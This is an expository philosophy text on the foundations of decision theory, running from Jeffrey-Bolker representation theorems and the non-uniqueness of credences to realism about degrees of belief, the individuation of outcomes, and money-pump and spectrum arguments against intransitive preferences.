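Watching them learn doesn't help to tell them apart either. Suppose both hear a forecast that is twice as likely if it will rain as if it will stay dry. Her credence in rain rises to 2/3 and his to 4/5. A pound paid only if it rains is now worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 to her, and a pound paid only if it stays dry is worth 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. For him, the values are 4/5 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 1/5 × 1.5 = 0.3. Both value the first pound twice as much as the second.

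Savage's theorem assigns a credence of 1/2 to both of them. His P is unique only if we assume that outcomes have the same value in every state, which is false for the man with the picnics. P3 and P4 don't rule this out, because they hold whenever a state scales the value of every outcome by the same factor.

*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) shows that measuring outcomes in something with a stable value can be ambiguous. Suppose the dollar will be worth either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar only if the rate is 100 and getting a dollar only if it is 200. If dollars have a constant value, her credence in each exchange rate is 1/2. But a yen buys twice as many dollars in the first case, so she values a yen there twice as much as a yen in the second. If yen have a constant value, her credences must be 2/3 and 1/3.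 Both descriptions satisfy Savage's postulates and fit her choices equally well. Whether one of them gives her real credences depends on whether credences are more than a way of describing preferences.

### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher, avoided constant acts by dropping the division into states, outcomes and acts. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the agent has preferences over propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". An act is a proposition too, one that she can make true. Each proposition has a probability P and a desirability, which we can write as des. If A and B can't both be true,

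des(A or B) = [P(A) · des(A) + P(B) · des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probability given that it is true. If a swim has a desirability of 10 without a cramp and −30 with one, and the chance of a cramp given that she swims is 1 in 20, the swim has a desirability of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8. The desirability of a swim with a cramp is itself an average over drowning and not drowning. The theory has no final outcomes, and nobody has to imagine a coin that controls the weather, since every proposition keeps the probability she actually gives it.

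In Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, an agent's acts can be evidence about the world. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. If both are nice, each gets 5, and if both are nasty, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you think your twin has a 0.9 chance of doing whatever you do. Being nice then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and being nasty 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. A follower of Savage can treat the twin's choice as a state whose probability doesn't depend on your choice, and then being nasty has the higher expected utility whatever that probability is. Broome agrees with most people that being nasty is the rational choice, since being nice doesn't cause your twin to be nice. But he thinks Jeffrey's theory is still a good account of which news would be better to receive, and it would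 be good news to learn that you were going to be nice.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory and set out its interpretation in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The theorem requires the propositions to form an atomless algebra. An algebra contains the negation of every proposition in it and the disjunction ("A or B") of any two. It is atomless if every proposition in it except the contradiction can be divided into more specific ones, without end. Bolker also requires the algebra to contain disjunctions of infinitely many propositions.

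The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction, and the ranking satisfies Completeness, Transitivity and a form of continuity. Two further axioms concern propositions that can't be true together. By the averaging axiom, if she prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between A and B, she is indifferent between each of them and "A or B". Broome notes that this is much weaker than the Independence axiom, which covers mixtures in any proportions. Averaging rules out propositions with a probability of zero, since if N were one, "A or N" would rank equally with A. Bolker leaves them out of the algebra.

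The impartiality axiom plays the same role as Savage's P4. Suppose A and B both have a desirability of 0, and C has a desirability of 10 and a probability of 0.2. If A and B each have a probability of 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have a desirability of 5. If B's probability is 0.3 instead, the desirability of "B or C" drops to 4. So we can test whether A and B are equally likely by checking whether the agent is indifferent between the two disjunctions. Impartiality requires the test to give the same result for every C that the agent ranks above or below A and B. Broome finds it unsatisfactory that we need expected utility to explain an axiom that is supposed to help justify it, but he points out that P4 has the same defect.

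### One ranking, many probabilities

Bolker's axioms guarantee that some P and des represent the agent's preferences, but these are much less unique than Savage's. Given one pair, we can construct others:

des′(A) = [a · des(A) + b] / [c · des(A) + d]

P′(A) = P(A) · [c · des(A) + d]

The constants must meet three conditions. First, ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the propositions in the same order. Second, c · des(T) + d must equal 1, where T is the certainly true proposition, so that P′(T) is 1. Third, c · des(A) + d must be positive for every A, so that no probability is zero or negative. The probabilities change unless c is 0, in which case only the zero and unit of des change, as in Savage's theory.

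Suppose someone thinks tomorrow will be either sunny or rainy, with equal probability. Sun has a desirability of 1 and rain −1, so T has a desirability of 0. Let a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5. The first condition holds because ad − bc = 1, and the second because 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1. The factor c · des + d is 1.5 for sun and 0.5 for rain, so the third condition also holds, provided that everything in the algebra has a desirability above −2.

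| | P | des | P′ | des′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Sun or rain (T) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions give the same preference order, even for more complicated propositions, because des′ always rises with des. But in one version she thinks sun and rain are equally likely, and in the other she thinks sun is three times as likely as rain. If no proposition has a desirability above 1 or below −1, c can be any number between −1 and 1. Since P′(sun) is 0.5 × (1 + c), her preferences then fit every credence in sun strictly between 0 and 1.

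Her preferences still fix some of her beliefs. If two propositions have the same desirability, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, and a proposition that she ranks equally with T keeps its exact probability.

Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, says Jeffrey's theory determines probabilities less precisely than Savage's because it uses a smaller set of preferences. Savage can ask whether an agent would rather have £100 if it is sunny or £100 if it rains. Jeffrey's agent only ranks propositions with the probabilities they already have, so we can't attach the same prize to each kind of weather and see which she prefers.

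In Jeffrey's theory, the probabilities are unique if and only if desirability is unbounded both above and below. In that case, c · des + d would be negative somewhere unless c were 0. Unbounded desirabilities are possible in this theory, since nobody can combine propositions into a St Petersburg gamble. Savage's theory gives unique probabilities but requires bounded utilities. Broome says it isn't clear what preferences have to be like for desirabilities to be unbounded in both directions. Desirabilities that are unbounded in only one direction can always be rescaled into bounded ones, so being unbounded doesn't have to mean that anything is extremely good or bad.

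### Joyce's and Bradley's repairs

Joyce solves this by adding a second ranking, which orders propositions by how likely the agent finds them. His Coherence axiom connects the two rankings. Suppose she is indifferent between X₁ and Y₁, and between X₂ and Y₂, but prefers either of X₁ and Y₁ to either of X₂ and Y₂. Suppose she also thinks X₂ and Y₂ are equally likely. Then she should prefer "X₁ or X₂" to "Y₁ or Y₂" exactly when she thinks X₁ is more likely than Y₁. With suitable axioms for both rankings, the probabilities are unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to a choice of zero and unit. In the weather example, her belief that sun and rain are equally likely rules out the second version.

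An obvious objection is that this no longer derives credences from preferences, since it starts with beliefs. Joyce thinks it is right to start there. He argues that reducing the rules for rational belief to rules for rational desire is a mistake, and that the attempt forces theorists to make unrealistically strong assumptions about preferences. He also extends the theorem to beliefs and desires under a supposition, so it can support either side in the twins' dilemma. Both sides suppose that you are nice, but one asks what this would be evidence for and the other asks what it would cause.

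Bradley's solution uses only preferences, but over more things. He adds conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". When T has a desirability of 0, the value of a conditional prospect in his theory is

des(if A then B) = P(A) · [des(A and B) − des(A)].

Suppose that, on the first version of her attitudes, a picnic would raise the desirability of a sunny day from 1 to 2, and a trip to the cinema would raise that of a rainy day from −1 to 0. She thinks both outings are unlikely, and sunny and rainy days still average 1 and −1. Sun and rain each have probability 0.5, so "if it's sunny, we'll have a picnic" is worth 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5, "if it rains, we'll go to the cinema" is worth 0.5 × (0 − (−1)) = 0.5, and she is indifferent between them. On the second version, sun has probability 0.75 and rain 0.25, the picnic raises the desirability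 of a sunny day from 2/3 to 1, and the cinema raises that of a rainy day from −2 to 0. The two conditionals are then worth 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so she prefers the cinema one. We can find out which version is right by asking her to choose between the two conditionals.

Bradley proves that preferences over enough of these prospects determine a unique probability, and desirabilities up to a choice of scale. Savage's acts are conditional prospects of the form "if the state is in E, this outcome, and otherwise that one", so Bradley can treat Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as special cases of his own that cover different kinds of prospect. He doesn't need Savage's impossible acts, because "if it rains, it will be dry" is a contradiction in his system and the agent doesn't have to rank it.

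A drawback of Bradley's approach is its unusual logic. Bradley accepts Adams's thesis, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, that a rational credence in "if A then B" equals the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that this can't hold in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions with ordinary probabilities. Many philosophers concluded that the thesis is false. Bradley thinks the way people reason with conditionals supports it, so he gives up the assumption that conditionals obey the same logic as other propositions.

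## What a representation theorem says about the agent

If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of a representation theorem, we can represent her as maximizing expected utility. It doesn't follow that she has the credences and utilities in the representation, or that she uses them to make decisions. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can also represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

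Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes starts out as an expected utility maximizer, and that a blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he very much wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same credences and utilities as before the blow, and they no longer describe what he believes or wants. Meacham and Weisberg accept that such a state may be impossible, because our preferences may partly determine what we believe and want, but they answer that this is an extra assumption about minds and not part of the theorem.

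### Realists and constructivists

Realists think credences and utilities are states of mind that cause or justify preferences, while constructivists think they only summarize preferences. Suppose someone prefers to take an umbrella on her walk. A realist can say she prefers this because she thinks rain is likely and hates getting wet. For a constructivist, her credences and utilities summarize this preference along with all her others, as a football team's place in the league table summarizes its results but doesn't cause them.

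Okasha (2015) writes in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that philosophers are typically realists and economists typically constructivists, though he calls the two readings "mentalistic" and "behaviouristic". But the philosophers James Dreier and David Velleman have defended constructivist views. Velleman takes the advice to maximize expected utility to mean only that one's preferences should satisfy the axioms.

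The debate is partly about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against economists who identify preference with choice. They say preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like the electrons that physicists can't observe directly. One can agree with them and still be a constructivist about utility, by treating preferences as real judgements and utilities as numbers that summarise them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should adopt the economists' behavioural reading of preference. Guala, in *Preferences*, rejects both views. He thinks preferences are dispositions that depend on a person's beliefs and can have many underlying causes, which would explain why economists are reluctant to say what preferences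 are.

Constructivists and realists disagree about what "maximize expected utility" requires of a person. According to constructivists, an agent who satisfies the axioms necessarily maximizes expected utility, because her utilities are whatever fits her preferences. Realists think she can satisfy every axiom and still choose badly given what she actually believes and wants. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones has a glass of aged single malt in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility given his beliefs and desires, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. If his other preferences fit this one, he violates no axiom, and we can represent him as a puritan who maximizes expected utility.

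If rational preferences satisfy the axioms, the representation theorem implies only that we can represent rational people as expected utility maximizers with probabilistic credences. A common argument concludes from the same premise and theorem that rational people actually are expected utility maximizers with probabilistic credences, which doesn't follow.

### The same preferences with other credences

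In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda argues that preferences consistent with probabilistic credences are also consistent with credences that break the laws of probability, unless we simply assume that the agent maximizes expected utility.

Suppose someone measures her confidence on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain), so that an ordinary credence of p becomes 1 + 9p. She gives heads and tails 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, but she gives "heads or tails" only 10. To evaluate an option, she subtracts 1 from her credence in each outcome, multiplies the result by the outcome's utility and adds up the products. If £0, £50 and £100 have utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1, a coin toss for £100 is worth 4.5 × 1 + 4.5 × 0 = 4.5 to her, and a sure £50 is worth 9 × 0.7 = 6.3. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7. The value she gives any option is nine times its expected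 utility, so she always chooses as an expected utility maximizer would.

An obvious reply is that she has the same credences on a different scale, just as 68°F and 20°C are the same temperature. Her numbers even follow a version of the addition rule, in which her credence in "heads or tails" is her credence in heads plus her credence in tails, minus 1.

This reply is less convincing for more drastic changes of scale. Meacham and Weisberg consider the function f(p) = 1/(1 − p) − 2, which can be negative, isn't additive, and is infinite when p is 1.

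| Ordinary credence p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 9p | 1 | 5.5 | 7.75 | 9.1 | 10 |
| f(p) | −1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | ∞ |

All three scales order propositions the same way, and each fits the same preferences when paired with a suitable rule for evaluating options. But the distances between propositions differ. The step from 0.5 to 0.75 is larger than the step from 0.75 to 0.9 on the ordinary scale, but only a third as large on the scale of f.

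Zynda holds that only the features shared by all these representations are real. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that she thinks it much more likely. Probabilism no longer makes sense, because it is a claim about numbers. Three rules from de Finetti about the order of likelihood remain: a tautology is more likely than a contradiction, everything else lies somewhere between the two (ties allowed), and adding the same alternative to two propositions, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change which is more likely. These rules still exclude some rival theories of rational belief.

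Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. Someone choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien hardly needs to think. If she has to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, she has to think a little harder, presumably because her credences are closer together. Without distances between credences, we also can't say that one person is more confident of something than another person is, which makes it hard to explain why only one of them asserts it.

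*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes an account of when two representations describe the same state of mind, on the grounds that without one it is unclear what realists mean when they say that a person has probabilistic credences.

### Linking the representation to the mind

Meacham and Weisberg argue that any assumption linking the representation to a real person's mind is either an unjustified empirical claim or a definition that makes the conclusion uninteresting.

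As an empirical claim, it seems false that people's actual credences and utilities are the ones in the representation, because their preferences would have to track their beliefs and desires very closely. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Many would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that they get more satisfaction from a bargain on groceries. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of someone's utility, the claim that she maximizes it is no longer interesting.

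A more cautious claim is that the representation is approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories of about the same complexity predict human choices better, though they acknowledge that some researchers still defend expected utility as a description. An even more cautious claim is only that the representation would be accurate for anyone whose preferences satisfied the axioms. This avoids conflict with the evidence, but only because no one has studied such a person. She might have probabilistic credences but combine them with her utilities in some unfamiliar way.

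The alternative is to define "credence" and "utility" as whatever the theorem assigns. Anyone who has credences in this sense has probabilistic ones, and people who violate the axioms don't have credences at all. Nobody could then violate the requirement to have probabilistic credences.

A constructivist might settle for the conclusion that rational people act *as if* they maximized expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg say that the theorem is then irrelevant, because this conclusion only repeats that rational people's preferences should satisfy the axioms. This seems too quick, because an agent can use the theorem to work out what her preferences commit her to, as when someone's attitudes to £20 and £50 settled how she should rank a lottery between them. But the weaker conclusion leaves the argument for probabilistic *beliefs* without support.

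Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, wants to keep the argument from representation theorems, but he worries that it makes rational belief depend on preferences, which may not belong in a theory of knowledge. Beliefs are connected to many other states, including fear and anger, and it would be odd if their link with preference defined them. He replaces the claim that preferences reveal credences with a claim about how the two *should* be related. If you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer getting a desirable prize if B is true to getting the same prize if A is true. On this view, Holmes is possible but irrational. Christensen argues that only probabilistic credences can be related in this way to preferences that satisfy the axioms.

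Meacham and Weisberg reply that the theorem shows only that a single *probabilistic* function satisfies Christensen's principle, and that many non-probabilistic functions satisfy it too. Someone whose credences are given by f also prefers to stake prizes on whatever she is more confident of. A stronger principle, that she ought to combine her credences and utilities by the expected utility formula, would rule f out, but it assumes part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Meacham and Weisberg conclude that we should defend probabilism and expected utility theory as we defend claims in ethics, by weighing their advantages and disadvantages and checking them against our judgements about cases.

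### The mother with one treat

The argument for probabilism also needs the premise that rational preferences satisfy the axioms. Whether someone's preferences satisfy them depends on how we describe the outcomes. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a problem about fairness to criticize Harsanyi's use of expected utility in ethics. In Mark Machina's well-known 1989 version, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a coin than simply give it to either one.

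This seems to violate Independence. Mixing "Benjamin gets it" half and half with "Abigail gets it" produces the coin toss, while mixing "Abigail gets it" with itself produces "Abigail gets it". Since the mother is indifferent about which child gets the treat, Independence requires her to be indifferent between these mixtures too. If the treat going to either child has a utility of 1, so does the toss.

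But she cares about fairness, which the description leaves out. Suppose "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets it because her mother picked her" count as different outcomes, and likewise for Benjamin. The outcomes with a toss can then have a utility of 1.2 and the others 1, so the toss is worth 1.2 and she no longer violates Independence.

This solution creates a technical problem. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires her to rank every lottery over these outcomes, including one in which Abigail is certain to get the treat after a fair toss. A toss that is certain to favor Abigail isn't fair, so the lottery is impossible, like some of Savage's constant acts.

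### How finely can we describe outcomes?

The more serious problem is that we can use this method to excuse anything. The coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. If the description of each cup includes the alternative she would turn down for it, her three choices involve six different outcomes, such as "one lump instead of two" and "one lump instead of three". We can give the chosen outcome in each pair a utility of 1 and the rejected one 0. No outcome appears in more than one pair, so these utilities are consistent and the cycle is gone. The same method works for any sequence of choices. As Gustafsson says in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the requirements of rationality are compatible with all behaviour unless we limit how finely we describe outcomes.

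Completeness still requires the agent to compare "one lump instead of two" with "one lump instead of three". But she can't choose between these, because each belongs to a different menu. If preferences only summarize choices, this comparison has no content that could show her to be inconsistent. A realist can at least ask whether she really cares which cup she turned down. But she might say yes, so asking isn't enough to save the axioms.

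In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If it isn't, rationality requires indifference between them. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him, and mountaineering to staying at home because staying would be cowardly. Maurice can say that his preferences aren't circular, because staying at home is a different and worse outcome when the alternative was mountaineering than when it was Rome. On Broome's proposal, this defence works only if it is rational to care about that difference.

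Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference is very similar. It treats two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Gustafsson considers whether this could lead to a contradiction, making one lump of sugar in a coffee the same as two, and two the same as three, but not one the same as three. This would happen if rationality required indifference between cups that taste the same. It doesn't here, because the coffee drinker wants to eat less sugar, which is a good reason to distinguish them.

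Both principles excuse the mother if it is rational to care about fairness, as most people would agree it is. Regret is a harder case. The person in the earlier example prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose the utility of $3 million is 1, $1 million is 0.45 and nothing is 0, except that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is −0.2. The even chance of $3 million is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is less than 0.45. In the second pair, the chance of $3 million is worth 1/3 and the chance of $1 million is worth 2/3 × 0.45 = 0.3. Both preferences now maximize expected utility. Whether she has violated Independence depends on whether it is rational to mind having turned down a sure million, which the axioms don't settle.

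Gustafsson's own arguments rely on a judgement of this kind. An agent facing a money pump might escape it by saying that a soured option is worse when she could have had the original. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to distinguish outcomes on this basis. The mother also cares about something that is over by the time a child has the treat, so he needs a reason why it is rational to care about a past toss but not about a past option. Perhaps the reason is that the toss gave each child an equal chance, while the agent in the money pump has treated nobody unfairly. But this is a claim about which things matter, and many people hoped that the axioms would not depend on such claims.

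Followers of David Hume often say that reason can require our preferences to be consistent but can't tell us what to care about. Broome argues that this combination is unstable, because Transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choices unless rationality requires us to be indifferent between some outcomes. Without such a requirement, a follower of Hume has no grounds for calling the coffee drinker irrational if she says she minds which cup she turned down.

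## Money pumps, spectrum arguments and transitivity

If it is irrational to care which cups of coffee one turned down, then the coffee drinker with circular preferences violates Transitivity. We still need a reason to think that violating it is irrational, and the best-known one is that someone could exploit her preferences to take her money.

### The dean's three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a professor. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank comes with only slightly less money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

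She starts with contract A. She pays the dean a $20 bribe to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her first contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean is offering her C again.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The argument requires only one payment, on the last trade, and any loss she cares about can replace the money.

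In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that she could see this coming. If she knows all the offers in advance, she can use backward induction. Suppose the last trade costs $20 and the others are free. If she held B, she would pay the $20 to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave her with A less $20. She prefers C to that, so she would keep C. Because she also prefers C to A, she accepts the first trade and turns down the second. She ends up with a contract she prefers and has lost nothing.

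### A pump for people who look ahead

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid Schick's objection by putting the payment first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the professor again holds A and knows every offer in advance. The dean first offers to let her keep A and make no further offers if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B, and if she refuses that too, he offers to swap A for C. Accepting either swap also ends the sequence.

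| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay $20 to keep A | A less $20 | B, because she would accept the second offer | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | Accept |
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |

She reasons backward from the third offer, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so looking ahead leads her to pay the dean $20 for a contract that is already hers.

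In 2000, Rabinowicz found a money pump that works against agents with foresight, but it relies on a questionable use of backward induction. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. To decide what to do at the start, the agent has to predict what she would do at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Someone who had made one mistake might well expect to make another. If the agent predicts certain mistakes, it becomes rational for her to refuse the first trade, and the pump fails.

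In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need only a weaker assumption, that the agent stays rational, and expects to, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. If refusing the first offer were rational, she would still be rational at the second. If refusing the second were rational too, she would expect to end up with C, though accepting would get her B, which she prefers. Refusing the second offer would therefore not be rational, so she would accept it and get B. But accepting the first offer would get her A less $20, which she prefers to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

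The payment can be very large. Suppose that each of her preferences holds even when the preferred option costs one cent more, however much she has already paid. The exploiter can then offer her A for $1,000,000.02. Each time she refuses, he offers the next option for a cent less, going from A to B to C and back to A, until he offers C for one cent. By the same reasoning, she accepts the first offer if she is rational, though the exploiter must be ready to make about a hundred million offers.

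Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, explains the two pumps again in one-syllable words. He complains that the point "has not quite caught on yet" and cites philosophers who were still using Schick's reply in 2020 and 2022.

### What the argument assumes

The full argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* has four main premises besides the weak form of backward induction:

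- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free by walking away.
- Decision-Tree Separability: options already passed up don't count.
- A margin for every preference: if an agent prefers X to Y, there is some souring of X that she still prefers to Y.
- No rational luck: preferences that force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation are irrational in all.

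Without the margin, the professor could avoid exploitation by never being willing to pay for anything. The premise that there is a margin is false of someone who cares only about things that come in whole units, such as cents, if even one cent is more than she would pay. Gustafsson's solution is to have her accept a small chance of losing a cent instead. The exploiter then gets her money only some of the time, but he still risks nothing.

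The "no rational luck" premise is modelled on moral luck. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian. Many of us think they are equally reckless, since only chance separated them. Similarly, two professors with the same circular preferences are supposed to be equally irrational even if only one has a corrupt dean. Richard Pettigrew has objected that an agent may think she is very unlikely ever to face such a scheme, but on this premise the odds don't matter. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open whether being exploitable shows that circular preferences are irrational.

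The scheme must also be possible, which is a real restriction because some preferences compare things that nobody could ever choose between. This is also why Gustafsson needs the previous section's rule about when two outcomes count as different. If staying at home when the alternative was Rome is a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, no dean could offer Maurice a full cycle of trades. Gustafsson thinks that what Maurice may reasonably care about is whether he is a coward, and Maurice can choose between mountaineering and the outcome of staying at home without being a coward.

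### When some of the preferences are indifferences

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Suppose another coffee drinker has the same palate as the first but doesn't mind how much sugar she eats. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. These preferences violate Transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her because she has no strict preference for the swap at the end, so the exploiter can't count on her to make it.

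Charging her for extra sugar makes her preferences cyclic. If two lumps cost a cent and three cost two cents, she prefers one lump for free to two for a cent, because they taste the same to her, and two for a cent to three for two cents for the same reason. But she also prefers three for two cents to one for free, because three taste better. This cycle makes her vulnerable to the Upfront Money Pump.

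This method assumes that if she is indifferent between two options, making one slightly worse makes her prefer the other. An opponent could object that this already assumes part of Transitivity. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. Gustafsson replies that this sort of indifference behaves like a preferential gap, for which he has a separate money pump.

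He also has a method that avoids the assumption. Suppose a die decides how many lumps she gets:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Gamble Y | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Gamble Z | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, she prefers what X gives her to what Y gives her, and on any other roll she is indifferent, so by dominance she should prefer X to Y. Likewise, she should prefer Y to Z because of rolls 5 and 6, and Z to X because of rolls 3 and 4. Her preferences among the gambles then form a cycle.

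This example gives her a reason to doubt dominance, though the principle is hard to deny when one's preferences are transitive. With a fair die, each gamble gives a one-in-three chance of each cup, so if she cares only about outcomes and their probabilities, she should be indifferent between the three. She can therefore say that dominance is a good rule only for people whose preferences are transitive. Gustafsson's argument doesn't need the events to be equally likely, but a principle that fails for a fair die is hard to rely on in other cases.

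### Plans, packages and memory

One objection is that the professor does nothing wrong. When the dean makes his first offer, she knows that she can't secure A for free because she would later trade it away, so paying $20 is sensible. Gustafsson agrees, but he is criticizing her preferences, not her choice. She can't trust herself to keep A because her preferences are circular.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 2002 that money pumps don't show that circular preferences are irrational. Rabinowicz (2006), in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments*, observes that money pumps work only on someone who decides issues one by one instead of deciding on the whole package. The professor would never choose A less $20 over A if the dean offered her both at once.

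Perhaps, then, the professor is like two players in a prisoner's dilemma, who can each be rational and still do worse than they could have done together. Brian Hedden has defended people with circular preferences in this way. Gustafsson replies that the players in a prisoner's dilemma want different things. The professor wants the same things throughout and knows at each offer exactly what she has done so far, so it is strange if she can't coordinate with herself.

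Arif Ahmed has a more practical defence, which he calls self-regulation. The professor should first ask which results she would choose if all of them were available at once. Since every contract is worse than some other, she can't pick the best. But she can exclude any result if another beats both it and everything it beats. This excludes A less $20, because A beats it and also beats B, the only thing it beats. Self-regulation then forbids any avoidable choice that might lead to an excluded result. So she refuses to pay the dean and ends up with B.

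Gustafsson replies that she still violates the principles in the proof above, because she knows that refusing leads to B and she prefers A minus $20 to B. Ahmed answers that nobody has exploited her. Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, since the question is whether circular preferences are rational. But the threat of exploitation was supposed to make the argument compelling, and in this case the argument against her relies on backward induction alone.

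He therefore offers another scheme. Suppose the professor has a ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal chances. The dean offers to take $20 now and make no further offers. If she refuses, he will wait for the draw and then offer to swap her contract for one she likes better, for $40. She would accept whatever she drew, swapping A for C, B for A or C for B. Refusing therefore gives her an equal chance of each contract less $40, while paying now gives her the same chances less $20, so she pays. Self-regulation doesn't help. She would do better to keep the ticket and pay nothing, but she can't rely on herself to refuse the later swap.

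The professor knows the dean's whole scheme and remembers everything she has done, which answers another common complaint, that money-pump arguments treat people as if they had no memory. She can notice that she is going round in a circle, but whether she can rationally stop for that reason depends on Decision-Tree Separability. This requires only that, when the dean offers to swap A for C, she choose as she would if he had started with that offer. If she could instead refuse because she had planned to, she would keep A without paying. Whether such resolute choice is rational matters even more for Independence, so the arguments about it belong in that discussion.

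The complaint also has a version about preferences. *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that the argument assumes past trades don't affect what the agent prefers now. Someone who denies this assumption is describing outcomes more finely, so Gustafsson's rule about which differences count applies here too.

### From agony to an itch

The professor's preferences aren't silly, because a small difference in pay matters less to her than a difference in rank, but a large difference in pay matters more. The American philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that what is really better can have the same structure. Temkin's claim is about "all things considered better than", not about anyone's preferences.

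Their best-known examples are spectrum arguments. Suppose we can measure the intensity of pain on a scale where 100 is agony and 1 is a mild itch. Pain 1 is a day of agony, and each pain after that is one point less intense and lasts twice as long.

| | Intensity | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pain 1 | 100 | 1 day |
| Pain 2 | 99 | 2 days |
| Pain 3 | 98 | 4 days |
| Pain 11 | 90 | almost 3 years |
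| Pain 51 | 50 | about 3 trillion years |
| Pain 100 | 1 | about 1.7 × 10²⁷ years |

Two days of near-agony seem worse than one day of agony, and four days of a pain that is barely milder again seem worse than two. In general, it seems worse to have a pain that is only a little less intense and lasts much longer. So each pain is worse than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the itch must be worse than the day of agony. But many people think a mild itch is better than agony, however long it lasts. (If a day of agony seems too short for this, the sequence can start with a year.)

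If all these judgements are correct, betterness isn't transitive. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* distinguishes this claim from the claim that betterness is strictly intransitive. The relation "is the mother of" is strictly intransitive, because if A is the mother of B and B is the mother of C, A is never the mother of C. Rachels and Temkin claim only that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

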